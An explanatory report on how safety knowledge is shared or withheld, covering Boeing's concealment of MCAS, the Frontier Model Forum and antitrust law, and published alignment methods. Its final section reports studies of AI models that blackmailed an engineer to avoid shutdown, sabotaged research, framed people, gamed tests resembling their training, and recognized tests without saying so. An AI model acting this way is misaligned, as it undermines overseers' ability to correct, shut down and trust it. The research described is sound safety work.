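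On November 17, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that Cruz expected Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on the rules for military aircraft.

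## The Boeing 737 MAX and what an aircraft maker kept back

Even if airlines don't compete on safety, aircraft makers compete on cost, and admitting to a safety problem can make an aircraft more expensive to buy or fly. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software that few pilots had heard of and that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The fullest account of what Boeing knew beforehand is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

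### New engines on an old design

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. But in the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

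The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them farther forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

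The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If the chance of a falsely high reading from one sensor is *p*, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that both give one on the same flight is

*p*<sup>2</sup>

With *p* at one in a million, MCAS would misfire once in a million flights if it used one sensor, and once in a trillion if it needed both to agree. (The real gain is smaller, because bad maintenance can affect both sensors.)

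Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refueling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. In 2013 an engineer suggested giving the MAX a computed check on its airspeed readings, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because pilots might need simulator training. The cost of adopting a safety measure, *K* in the two-firm model, can therefore keep a design from spreading even within one company.

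### The price of simulator training

The FAA grades the training that pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. Level A may only involve reading a bulletin, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B, which they can complete on a computer. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million on this contract, and nearly $400 million if Southwest used all its options.

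In June 2013 Boeing employees wrote that they were worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep calling it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. A Boeing employee authorized to act on the FAA's behalf approved the plan. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted Level B training, which it expected to take about two hours.

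In hindsight this was a terrible bargain, since by January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes and their aftermath at nearly $19 billion. Risking a loss that large to save $400 million is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the loss by less than about 2 percentage points. Boeing had more than $400 million at stake, because other airlines wanted cheap training too, but its employees do not seem to have thought they were taking such a gamble. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, although he added that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Commercial pressure may do harm by making people too ready to believe that a risk is small.

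### Who knew, and when

| What Boeing knew | When Boeing knew | When the FAA learned | When airlines learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot who responded slowly to an MCAS fault could lose the aircraft | November 2012 | By October 2019, when Congress made it public | By October 2019, in the same way |
| MCAS could move the stabilizer about four times as far as first planned, and at lower speeds | March 30, 2016 | Before certification, according to Boeing, but some officials learned only after the first crash | November 10, 2018 |
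| A warning of sensor trouble did not work on most aircraft | August 2017 | November 2018 | November 6, 2018 |

The first item came from a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The House Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to.

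The second item followed from test flights in which the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's managers approved a stronger MCAS that could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and committee staff could not determine whether the pilot did.

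The warning in the third item, the AOA Disagree alert, warns pilots when the two sensors give different readings. Boeing had told airlines that the alert was standard on every MAX, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). But the display software tied it to an optional indicator, so more than 80 percent of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing had tested that software in 2015 and missed the mistake. Records that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained include a Boeing presentation about the error, dated August 22, 2017. Boeing decided to put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020. Its staff drafted a notice to airlines, but Boeing never sent it. A year later, Boeing gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

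### From the first crash to the second

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor took off for Jakarta. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the step that had saved the aircraft. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

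Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on November 6 about false sensor readings that could push the nose down. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct a dangerous condition. Neither Boeing nor the FAA named MCAS, though the FAA had included it in a draft before removing it. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) notes that both documents described the disagree alert as working only on aircraft with the optional indicator, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA what its engineers had found in 2017 until after both were issued. Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines on November 10, after they had asked about it.

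In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. A rough calculation shows why the danger may have looked tolerable for a while. If the fleet grew to 3,600 aircraft, about the number on order when the FAA approved the design, and each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 7,200 years of flying by a single aircraft. If 300 were in service that winter, they would fly a combined 75 years in the next three months, with about a 1 percent chance of a crash. That is still very high for a known defect in a new airliner, and two crashes within five months suggest that the real risk was higher. A year later the FAA's head of aviation safety said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

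At the end of January 2019 Boeing was still arguing that MCAS did not affect flight safety or the skills pilots needed, and it asked the FAA to require only Level A training on the system. On March 10 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13.

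Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended the simulator training it had tried hard to avoid. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 and required the new software.

### Boeing's account

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. It also said it had told regulators about the wider operating range and that FAA staff had seen the stronger version in test flights. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company had left MCAS out of the training manual to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

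The committee accepted some of this. Boeing did give the FAA information about MCAS, and after the first crash an FAA office drafted a review that found no breach of the rules. But an international panel of regulators found that Boeing had failed to update some certification documents after the redesign, and had scattered the information about MCAS among groups that did not work together. Information scattered this way does not help a regulator much if nobody there can put it together.

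In a statement reprinted in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, Boeing defended its silence about the alert by saying that pilots did not need it to fly safely and that nobody had ever considered it a safety feature. Boeing's experts reviewed the question in 2017 and again after the Lion Air crash, and reached the same conclusion both times. The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert, but said that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design. TribLive reports that the FAA also said telling airlines earlier would have helped reduce confusion. A working alert might not have saved Flight 610, but it could have pointed the previous day's crew and the mechanics to the sensor.

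Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their final report and notes that Boeing's part set off the disaster but would not have been enough on its own. Boeing has accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that a victim's widow heard the company admit this in open court. The jury in Chicago awarded the family $29 million, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

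### Where voluntary sharing stops

The airlines' data pool could not have made up for what Boeing withheld. Recordings from routine flights reveal a fault only after it has occurred in the air, and the MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months before the first crash. Boeing could see the weakness years earlier in its drawings and simulator tests. The flight of October 28 produced operating data on the fault, but the most useful part did not reach even the next crew at the same airline.

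Airlines pool data about hazards any of them might face, but what Boeing knew about MCAS concerned only its own aircraft. Telling Airbus would have protected nobody, since Airbus did not use MCAS, and could have helped Airbus win sales. Boeing's customers and regulators needed the information, but they could also make Boeing pay for simulator training. An AI developer that discovers a weakness in a model it has already sold has a similar reason to delay telling its customers.

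The law provides two ways around such reluctance. First, regulators can issue binding orders. An airworthiness directive needs neither the manufacturer's consent nor a vote among airlines, and a grounding order stops every aircraft it covers from flying. Second, governments can compel an investigation. Under an international treaty, the country where an airliner crashes is responsible for investigating, and other countries can send representatives. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* describes how Australia's accident investigators joined the Indonesian inquiry as representatives. The public Indonesian report also includes an American investigator's history of how the FAA certified MCAS. Congress had the power to go further, and it published internal emails that Boeing probably would not have released voluntarily.

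Regulators used both powers only after Flight 610 had crashed, and the FAA's first order did not prevent the crash of Flight 302. A regulator also needs to understand the product before it can give the right order. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the 10-second test, and none of them told the FAA. Having several regulators helped, because China and Europe could ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA.

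### How typical was the MAX?

The strongest objection to drawing general lessons from the MAX is that it is so well documented because it went so badly wrong. Nobody has reviewed 600,000 pages about an ordinary aircraft program to see how often a manufacturer reports faults promptly. The unsent notice about the alert suggests that Boeing normally told airlines about such problems, and Boeing's tanker shows that its engineers could build a safer MCAS. The MAX also combined a hurried response to Airbus with an old design and a contract that penalized extra training.

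Some evidence suggests that Boeing's problems extended beyond the 737 MAX. In 2013 regulators grounded its 787 after two battery incidents, and the NTSB later found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorized representatives, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The Boeing case shows that one of the largest aircraft makers hid what it knew when disclosure threatened its sales, even in an industry famous for sharing safety knowledge, but it does not show that aircraft makers usually do this.

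## The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

Six large American AI developers have a private channel for warning one another about dangers in their models. They run it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, under an agreement that the Forum announced in March 2025. The channel carries warnings about flaws and attackers, much like the reports that software companies send one another. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, limits what else the companies can safely discuss. In 2026, members of Congress proposed an exemption for AI.

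### What the members agreed to exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information, which only members receive.

| Category | Examples | Kind of safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and tampering with training data | Flaw reports |
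| Threats | People who may try to break into a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use | Mostly operating data |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own | Test results, which resemble operating data |

None of the three categories explicitly includes alignment methods or any other design knowledge. Members have a place to report dangerous weaknesses they find in a rival's model, but they have made no known promise to tell each other if they find out how to make every model trustworthy.

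The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including safety research and safer model development, such as generating training examples to close a known gap. These rules limit what recipients may do with information, but they do not require anyone to share more.

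They could still ease the fear that a rival will use a shared safety method only to build a more capable model. That would lower *G*, the advantage the sharing company gives up, provided someone can detect a breach.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, points out that the Forum has no startups or smaller companies among its members. It also doesn't include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. These gaps matter if a disaster at any one company would hurt them all. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers.

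### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum has described its first year only in general terms. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols may contain some design knowledge, but the Forum does not say what they are. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous ends. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but gave no example.

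The Forum has not published the agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports the members exchange, whether all six contribute, how quickly a recipient fixes a flaw, or what happens to a member that withholds information.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help criminals. The Forum also argues that companies will stop sharing if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents. Airlines agreed to similar terms when they pooled their flight data.

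NASA and Project Zero both publish basic figures on the reports they handle, and the Forum could do the same without revealing any jailbreaks. The airline pool also has government members on its board, whereas the Forum's channel is open only to the companies.

### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported attempts to copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Just Security, the disclosures together revealed a pattern of industrial-scale copying by Chinese companies. The copiers used deceptive methods to get access and collected large numbers of answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

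Distillation also has many legitimate uses, and a single provider may see too little of a copying campaign to recognize it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that companies compare account details, network addresses, behavior patterns and prompt fingerprints.

The Forum's members have done little of this together. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that antitrust law had forced them to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

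*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) makes a safety case for acting against distillation. A distilled model acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier releases it for anyone to download, criminals can use it without a company watching for misuse. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between 4 and 6 months. Defenders need the lead because they are still working through the backlog of software flaws that AI has found.

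A company that copies a model also avoids much of the cost of developing one and can undercut the original developer's prices. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on a separate proposal for federal guidance on distillation. One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

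Cooperation against distillation would serve both purposes, but the commercial motive alone would be enough to explain it. Each member loses customers if a foreign rival copies its model, and it gives up very little by telling the others which accounts look suspicious, so *G* in the two-firm model is close to zero. Because *G* could be very large for a valuable alignment method, the companies' eagerness to cooperate against distillation is weak evidence that they would share such a method.

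One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the companies would also want to act together against someone copying a model with no dangerous abilities, such as a program that writes advertisements. If so, they would be defending their sales.

### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

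Safety carries limited weight in this test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unsafe. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads the case as arguably barring officials from excusing harm to competition because of benefits unrelated to competition.

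The antitrust risk for AI companies depends on what they exchange and whether they also agree to limit their own conduct. The general principles suggest roughly the following for AI.

| What the companies do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company publishes an alignment method | Very low, because it has made no agreement with a rival |
| One company tells another about a jailbreak | Low, because this has little to do with prices or output |
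| Two companies trade alignment methods in private | Usually low, but higher if they also agree to stop looking for better ones |
| Companies exchange prices or plans for unreleased models | Considerable, because each can adjust its plans to match the others |
| Companies agree to refuse the same customers | Considerable, because it may amount to a boycott |
| Companies agree to delay their next models | High, because courts may treat it as a limit on output, possibly illegal per se |

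Some agreements in the riskier rows could make people safer. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to let the government examine new models for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order. Each might be willing to wait 90 days if its rivals did too, but would fall behind if it waited alone. Limits on early access have the same problem. If three companies have similar models and only two restrict access to trusted partners, someone who wants to copy a model can use the third company's.

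A company that discovers an alignment method can publish it without an agreement of this kind, and each rival can decide for itself whether to use it. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for keeping the method secret, though it may discourage the company from helping a particular rival implement it.

### Whether the companies need permission

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced AI systems. He asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

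Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because Lehane was speaking of cooperation on safety in general, while Amodei wanted competitors to slow down together. Airlines are a good precedent for sharing reports of hazards, but they do not agree to fly less, so their example gives little support to an agreement among AI companies to delay their products.

Anthropic had made a more modest request in 2024, when it asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law already allowed. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter cooperation, even if that fear has little basis in law.

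Schnabel and Crane describe a scenario in which a researcher finds a problem that also affects a competitor's model and wants to call someone there. The company's lawyers have no clear antitrust rule to apply, and a proper analysis would take time. The researcher is busy and may not even ask them. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, made matters worse by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can ask either agency about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

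The two-firm model can include this fear. Let *r* be the chance that sharing leads to an antitrust case, and *F* what the case would cost company A. A gains by sharing if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G* + *r* × *F*

In the original example, where B was certain to adopt the method, A gained $300 million and gave up $200 million, for a net gain of $100 million. If a lawsuit would cost $2 billion, a 5 percent chance of one cancels that gain. An exemption that reduced *r* to zero would restore it. But in the version where a disaster at B would cost A only $5 billion, A would keep the method to itself even if the law were perfectly clear.

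It is hard to say how often the law is the real obstacle. Much of the evidence comes from the companies and from people who want an exemption, and a company that does not want to help a rival may find it easier to blame its lawyers. Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill, but they accept that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The Forum's channel and OpenAI's talks with its competitors show that existing law leaves some room for cooperation.

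### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Companies once had the same worry about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC reported that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing such warnings with competitors. The agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind. Their statement was reassuring about federal enforcement, but it could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

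Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Schnabel and Crane think the Act made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much of what was legal.

The 2015 Act covers traditional cybersecurity, so it would probably cover a warning about hackers trying to steal a model from a company's servers, but not a warning that a model has learned to deceive the people supervising it.

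The Act is also due to expire unless Congress renews it. ArcaMax, a news site, reports that a long-term renewal stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. The proposed Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would extend the existing Act through fiscal 2035, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Companies that rely on this temporary exemption for a permanent channel could lose their protection because of an unrelated political dispute.

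### The Banks-Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an AI bill modeled on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, as long as they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and their plans. They would not have to wait for the department's approval.

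The bill lists six risks:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, or tools for cyberattacks.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.
4. AI becomes much harder for people to oversee, control or shut down.
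5. AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
6. Someone gains unauthorized access to AI, either creating one of these dangers or acting for one of the four countries.

The first and last of these would cover much of the distillation that worries the Forum's members, but not an American startup that copied a harmless model.

The fourth could cover an alignment method, although the Forum's categories do not name one. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so company A could give B its code and send engineers to help install it. B would need internal controls to limit other uses of this help.

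The companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and at most an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other aim. Many alignment methods also improve the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. If a rival sued, the companies would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for safety alone. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing a method that also improves the product.

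Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop any cooperation that failed the bill's tests or was likely to increase the listed risks overall. But the notices of planned delays would be secret, so the public might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay their models.

Google was the only member of the Forum listed as a supporter of the bill in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that if companies could coordinate without legal risk they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill would not require companies to share anything, so how much they shared after it passed would show how much antitrust law had deterred them.

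### In and out of the defense bill

The sponsors also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Representative Bob Latta had offered an almost identical text as an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On September 15, Claims Journal cited one unnamed person in reporting that the Banks-Schiff proposal was now part of the defense bill.

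*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) appeared two days later. Gold wrote that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year. The weaker "sought to add" in her headline suggests but does not confirm that the exemption had since been dropped. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. Lawmakers were still negotiating in early December, and the exemption had not become law. The separate Senate bill had gone to the Judiciary Committee.

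By then the idea had powerful opponents. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reports that on September 15 Senator Ted Cruz called the AI companies' warnings and requests "lunacy", and Senator Josh Hawley said he would never consent to an exemption that let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. The same day FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that this was his personal opinion. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

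Antitrust experts were calmer but also mostly against an exemption. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, and many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The experience of 2014 counts against relying on guidance alone.

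The critics' strongest objection applies to agreements to slow down, which could let today's leading companies protect their position while they wait. It is much weaker against an engineer telling a competitor how to fix a dangerous flaw. The Banks-Schiff bill put both kinds of cooperation in the same exemption, and Amodei's essay drew attention to slowdown agreements, the more controversial kind. Congress could protect the exchange of safety information and assistance separately, because a company can help a rival make its model safer without either agreeing to delay a release.

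## Alignment methods that AI developers publish or withhold

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't name alignment methods, but AI developers have published several. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread furthest. Researchers at two competing laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, published it together in 2017.

### Training on human feedback

The inventors wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. In their experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learned to score clips in a way that fitted those choices. If it scores one clip *s* points above another, it predicts that a person will prefer that clip with probability

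1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. People compared pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the one they preferred. A model learned from these choices to score the robot's behavior, and the difference between two clips' scores predicts which one a person will prefer. Equal scores give each clip a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring clip about an 88 percent chance. The robot practiced whatever earned high scores and could do a backflip after about 900 human choices. The same method can train a chatbot, with people comparing two answers to the same question.

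For several years, mainly researchers were interested in training language models on human feedback. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by mid-2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta all had chatbots trained this way.

The timing suggests that developers adopted the method because it helped sales. The safety argument for it was as good in 2017 as in 2023, but by 2023 it was clear that customers liked the result. This made *K*, the cost of adoption in the two-firm model, negative. Concern about safety still deserves credit for the invention, because people who worried about AI risk did the early research before there was a product to sell.

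Wide adoption doesn't prove that a method has made the world safer. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that training with human feedback made chatbots practical, and that profits from chatbots paid for more work on capabilities. Researchers still disagree about whether the overall effect was good.

### Teaching Claude Why

Training on human feedback also did not prevent all bad behavior. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an office assistant learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models tried to blackmail him.

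Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to fix this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When it acted on its own, it seemed to treat the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behave like an AI in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

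The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often each copy took the unethical option in tests involving blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
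| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behavior did little when the examples left out the reasons for it. Training on advice to people with ethical problems worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about the AI's own dilemmas, although the advice looked much less like the tests. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

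Training a model on examples that resemble a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The improvement lasted when they gave similarly trained models further reinforcement learning.

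Anthropic invented and evaluated these methods itself, and it ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misbehavior tests, but Kutasov and colleagues accept that it might still cause harm in a situation they did not think to test. They also don't fully understand why the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

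A rival could try the advice method with few resources. The paper describes each step, and 3 million tokens is only about as much text as 25 novels. The researchers hope that colleagues at other companies will apply similar techniques. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had done so, because developers seldom describe their training data in detail and have little reason to say publicly that a competitor had a better idea.

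### What else developers have published

Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* collects reactions to it, including two from OpenAI. Boaz Barak welcomed the release and said that sharing and public discussion were the best way to develop methods for shaping AI. Jason Wolfe was eager to read it, but noted that it might differ on key points from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document of this kind. These comments show interest, but they don't show that OpenAI has adopted anything from the constitution. A competitor that rejected every value in it could still copy the technique of training a model on documents that explain the model's values.

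Anthropic also gives away tools for testing models. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Bloom, an open-source tool that automates tests of behavior, and Petri, which uses AI to question a model over many turns and look for misconduct. A new version of Petri added 70 scenarios and made it harder for a model to notice that it was being tested. Such tools are easier to give away than training methods because they do little to improve a rival's product, and a company whose models behave well gains if everyone uses the same test. But a rival could train its models to pass Petri, and would then have the problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

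Another tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have captured much of the information. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. The researchers released their code and versions of the tool already trained for popular open models, all of which anyone can download.

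The clearest sign of one company's published safety work influencing another comes from Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, announced that their team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on more immediate safety problems instead. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one of his influences was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests. A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Nanda's team took from Anthropic an idea of which problems were worth studying, which is much easier to adopt than a training method.

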